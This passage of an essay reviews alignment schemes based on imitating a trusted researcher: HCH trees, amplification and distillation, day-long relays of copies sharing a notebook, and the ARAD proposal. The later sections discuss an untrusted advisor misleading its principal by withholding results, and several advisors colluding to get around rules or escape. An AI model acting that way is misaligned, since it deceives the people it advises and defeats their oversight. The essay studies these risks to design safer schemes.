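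The tree avoids one problem with the thousand-year Joe. It isn't clear what "a human thinking for 10,000 years" would mean, but every copy in the tree is Joe at 40 with a question in front of him. The living Joe could take any copy's place and show what he would answer. Christiano described HCH as his best precise specification, at the time, of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

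The tree's answer may not be as good as that of somebody who had thought for a long time. In one discussion, a participant saw no reason to expect that it would be. A defender replied that the two didn't have to be literally equivalent, as long as a large team of copies without expertise could do as well as one expert. For example, a business owner may be unable to write a good contract today but could do it after studying law for a year. The hope is that a huge team of copies of the owner could write an equally good contract without any of them studying for a year. The team in this example had 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰, so nobody meant it as a practical estimate.

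The tree may also be untrustworthy even if Joe is trustworthy. Each copy sees a small question and returns a short answer, and a copy asked how quickly a certain chemical spreads in air may not know why someone is asking. Perhaps no copy sees the whole project, so the tree could help with one that Joe would refuse if he saw all of it.

A laboratory could approximate HCH by letting the real Joe answer questions with help from the current machine, training the machine on his answers, and repeating. The general method is called iterated distillation and amplification. In amplification, a person and several copies of the machine produce something better than one of them could alone, and in distillation, a faster model learns to imitate the result.

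In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen raised two doubts about training HCH like this. First, if the real person always acts as the manager at the top, the machine gets no further training on lower-level jobs, such as making a good spreadsheet for the manager. Second, the shape of the tree is fixed. Cohen preferred a flexible hierarchy, in which copies in charge can move resources around and change who reports to whom. Such a hierarchy would probably get more done, but it would have to last longer than a single question, so somebody in it would have to remember what the organisation is doing.

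One commenter also questioned whether the later rounds of training are worthwhile, arguing that if the first distilled assistant is already nearly as faithful as an upload, a trusted team of fast copies could stop dangerous AI and work out the next steps without any tree. Christiano replied that the first assistants needn't be anything like uploads. He expected them to be better than people at some things and worse at others, and to try to help their user without sharing most of the user's values. The commenter then wondered whether the one living person would delay everything, since that person would have to settle every question about values.

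### The same morning again and again

A relay lets later copies build on earlier work without any copy growing old. One reply to Wentworth's post on simulating researchers compared such a scheme to *Groundhog Day*, the film in which a man relives the same day. The researcher wakes up on the same date every time, with no memory of the earlier rounds but with a written record of all the work so far. More realistically, the starting date would move forward with the real one.

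A thousand working years contain 250,000 eight-hour days. At 100 times human speed, each day takes 4.8 minutes, so a relay of one-day runs takes about 2.3 calendar years. A continuous run of 1,000 subjective years takes ten calendar years because it also includes evenings, nights and weekends.

The reply gave two reasons to prefer this to asking a model for work from the distant future. First, the imitator never has to predict far ahead, so it is less likely to produce text written by the hostile AI that Wentworth fears. Second, the situation stays closer to the training data, because the laboratory can occasionally ask the real researcher whether the predictions are still accurate.

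The second reason seems stronger to me, because it removes most of Joe's difficulty in getting up to speed. Each copy first sees the notebook on the morning it starts work. Joe can do the same, and he needs exactly as long to read it as a copy does. The laboratory could have him work one day in every 250 himself, for a total of 1,000 days over the whole relay, or four years of normal work. The copies could do most of their 2.3 years during his nights and weekends.

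But Joe would remember his earlier turns, and the copies wouldn't. Participants in the *Just Imitate Humans?* discussion noticed a similar mismatch. An imitator trained on a person who remembers yesterday's turn may make wrong predictions for a copy that can't remember it. The suggested remedy was to give the imitator a record of which earlier actions the real person chose, so that its predictions can account for what he is likely to remember.

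According to the reply, there is still a risk, though a milder one, if the imitator predicts that a hostile AI might take over during the repeated day itself. The risk is milder on any one day, but it adds up over many days. If the imitator gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of getting through the next 25 years, with the danger spread evenly, the chance of a takeover on a given day is about 0.04%. If it makes that prediction afresh on each of 250,000 mornings, about 95 of the entries in the notebook will be what it predicts a hostile AI would write, and every later copy will read them.

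The reply's remedy was to give the imitator enough information about the outside world to predict with confidence whether a takeover happens that day. For instance, the laboratory could repeat a day that has already passed without a takeover and include the next morning's news in the data. This should help a lot, at least until the laboratory wants the copies to work with results that came out after that day.

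### What comes back through the notebook

Switching off Joe's copy every evening erases everything that happened to it that day except the notes. A copy that became bored, bitter or careless in the afternoon is gone by the next morning. No copy runs long enough to forget Joe's first forty years, and nobody has to guess what Joe would be like at 540. Everything passed from one day to the next is text, which people can read much more easily than the inside of a neural network.

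But copies of Joe wrote all that text. Joe's recordings show him reading his own notes and his colleagues' drafts, and none show him reading a notebook in which thousands of copies of him each wrote a page before their runs ended. If the imitator uses the notebook to infer who is writing, its age and contents can still suggest someone other than Joe.

Mistakes can also pass from copy to copy through the notebook. If a copy records a false lemma as proved on day 12, the copy on day 13 has no memory of how shaky the argument felt. It sees a confident sentence in its own style and will probably trust it. Small errors therefore add up over a long relay. The KL divergence of the whole chain is the sum over all its decisions, as for a single run. With one decision a minute, 1,000 working years contain 120 million decisions, and keeping the total below 0.02 nats allows about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats for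 each. That is less than three times the allowance for a continuous run, and it is larger only because the relay leaves out evenings and weekends. When the copies work on separate cases, a mistake made on one day affects only that day's case.

Notes can also lose information. Suppose each copy rewrites the summary for the next and has a 99.9% chance of keeping any particular warning. The warning then has a 78% chance of surviving a working year of 250 handovers, and an 8% chance of surviving ten years. The laboratory can archive the original entry, but a copy will look for it only if it suspects that something is missing.

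The notebook soon becomes too long to read anyway. If each copy spends two hours of its day reading at 250 words a minute, it can read 30,000 words. At one 500-word page per day, the notebook reaches that length after 60 days. By the end of a 1,000-year relay, a 30,000-word summary has room for about one word for every eight days of work.

A good summary of most days takes much less than a page, since a thousand failed attempts may come down to one sentence. The harder problem is that the reader may not understand that sentence. If the field rests on ideas that take three years to learn, no copy of 40-year-old Joe will learn them in a morning. From then on, the relay can only apply the results it already has, unless somebody finds a faster way to teach the ideas.

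Scott Alexander wrote a story about alchemists who have this problem. Each generation has to spend years learning what the last one knew before it can add to it, so the art depends on people who rewrite the old knowledge to make it quicker to learn. Joe's laboratory could likewise set aside every tenth day for a copy that only improves the notes. That would take 10% of the working time and might save many times that much, but some ideas may take a person longer than a day to absorb, however well somebody explains them.

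Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, raised a similar worry in the *Just Imitate Humans?* discussion. Cohen wanted real people to occasionally take over from a much faster imitation, perhaps after looking at its last 100 actions. Wei Dai asked how anyone could usefully show it how to write a program after seeing only a small part of that program. He concluded that even a perfect imitator would copy a human with amnesia, who forgets everything between steps and has only old actions and notes to go on. Such a person can't program as well as someone with a normal memory.

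Cohen agreed with the description. He added that a single step could be a large piece of the program instead of one character, which would make the amnesia less of a handicap, just as it is less of a handicap in a three-month run than in a one-day run. But he had taken back an earlier suggestion that his imitation could learn new skills from a textbook.

Part of the problem is that Joe doesn't normally write down everything he learns. One commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* took its main lesson to be about people like him, whose learning leaves no written trace for a model to imitate. The laboratory could change how it records Joe by having him spend a few months starting each morning on someone else's half-finished problem and using his last hour to write notes for the person who takes over. The copies would then have examples of how he picks up and hands over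 work, but they would still lack what he can't put into words.

### Relays of people and programs

Ought, a research organisation, tried some of this with ordinary people in experiments on *factored cognition*, which means solving a large problem by dividing it among people who each do a small part and don't see the whole. If all went well, many people who each think briefly might match one person who thinks for a long time.

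In relay programming, each participant worked on a programming problem for ten minutes before the next one took over. Participants spent some of the later rounds cleaning up the notes and writing down clear next steps, and some problems seemed too hard to solve in ten-minute turns. This is roughly what we'd expect given the catching-up problem, but it's weak evidence about a working day, which is 48 times as long. The participants also had different habits, while Joe's copies would at least understand his abbreviations.

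Software researchers have tried something similar, called microtask programming. They split the work of fixing a bug, which might normally take hours, into self-contained pieces that each take less than 15 minutes and require little knowledge of the rest of the program. Whoever divides the work still needs to know how the program fits together.

AI agents now do much longer work as a series of shorter runs. When a session gets too long, the software can replace the early part with a summary, or start a fresh agent with a file of notes. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described porting Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript code, in 11 days with the help of such agents. Porting means rewriting a program for another language or system while keeping its behavior the same.

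This is far more than anyone could do in ten-minute shifts, and it suggests that notes and restarts are no great obstacle when the work suits them. But a port suits them unusually well, because the old program already defines the right behaviour and an agent can run tests to find where its new version differs. A test may also catch one agent's mistake before ten others build on it. Joe's theory of stable goals has no old version to compare with and no tests written in advance.

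The agents also had a human supervisor, Joe, who remembered on the eleventh day what had happened on the first. He could notice that two agents were working against each other, or that the notes no longer matched the code. So the relay included one mind that kept learning throughout. Joe could do this for 11 days, but not for a relay that goes through more than a working year's worth of notes every day.

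A restart probably helps only if somebody cleans the record first, since models often continue the errors and stray goals they find in it. A letter from the living Joe at the front of every notebook might also help. Similarly, in long programming sessions, a short reminder of its role mostly brought a model back to its usual manner.

Even so, Joe's copies might be considerably worse at relays than these agents, which probably learned to write useful notes through reinforcement learning.

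### Making the next copy smarter instead of older

Since short runs may cost so much capability, Wyeth wants to find safe ways of making a copy cleverer as well as faster. He had set one out in an earlier proposal, which he developed with help from the researcher Abram Demski. He calls it ARAD, for "adversarially robust augmentation and distillation". With Joe, it would go like this:

1. Joe acts as the *principal*, the person whose aims count.
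2. Engineers build an *advisor* that is slightly more intelligent than Joe but that nobody has to trust.
3. Joe consults the advisor under strict rules, which should guarantee that on average its advice can't leave him worse off by his own standards.
4. The laboratory records what Joe and the advisor do together and trains an imitator on the record.
5. The imitator becomes the new principal, gets a slightly smarter advisor, and the process repeats.

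The imitator in step 4 learns to do by itself what Joe could only do with help. Training passes this progress to the next copy, so no copy has to live for centuries or rely on a notebook it can't understand. The training also has a correct target, because Joe and his advisor are real people whom the laboratory can watch at work. The first recording has to be made at Joe's own speed. If it takes five years, a later recording of five years' work takes 18 days at 100 times human speed.

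The extra ability here comes from the advisor, which may be hostile, rather than from copies working together as in iterated distillation and amplification. The plan therefore depends mostly on the rules in step 3. At first, Joe would only ask for proofs of particular statements, and a program would check them. The advisor could fail to produce a proof, but it couldn't otherwise choose what to say.

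Wyeth uses a bet to show how an advisor can still mislead by withholding information. Joe can take $6, or have a machine pick one of ten locked boxes at random and pay him $10 if it holds a winning ticket. (In the original, the boxes are numbers, and opening one means solving a hard computation.) If the advisor shows Joe seven winning boxes, he should bet, because the bet is worth at least 0.7 × 10 = $7. If it shows him only five, he should be careful, because the advisor may have opened the other five in private and found that they all lose, in which case the bet is worth $5.

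Now suppose Joe can show that the other five locks are too hard for the advisor. Its silence about them then tells him nothing. If each has an even chance of winning, the bet is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = $7.50

and Joe should take it. Knowing what the advisor can't do lets him use advice that he would otherwise have to ignore.

Wyeth now doubts that the plan would work as it stands, because a large language model does an enormous amount of computation during training and keeps some of the results in its weights. The advisor's weights may therefore already contain a way to open the locks, even if the laboratory gives it only a second to think. Wyeth says that dealing with this properly would take a much stronger theory of learning than anyone has.

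Byrnes objected that the first distillation would already be a large step backwards if the imitator can't learn as Joe does, and that a better advisor wouldn't make up for this. He also worried that several advisors could share the same wrong goal and cooperate to get around the rules. Wyeth thought that unlikely, because each would come from a separate training run, but he accepted that they might cooperate to escape. So he wouldn't let one advisor alone design the rules for the next.

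Before he doubted the plan, Wyeth put the chance of a catastrophic failure at around 25% even if everybody did everything right. One of his fears was that a copied principal might go insane from isolation or reading the wrong piece of advice. He thought this would probably happen while the system was still close to human level, when people might be able to recover. He still considers ARAD useful as a simplified version of the alignment problem that theorists could make progress on.
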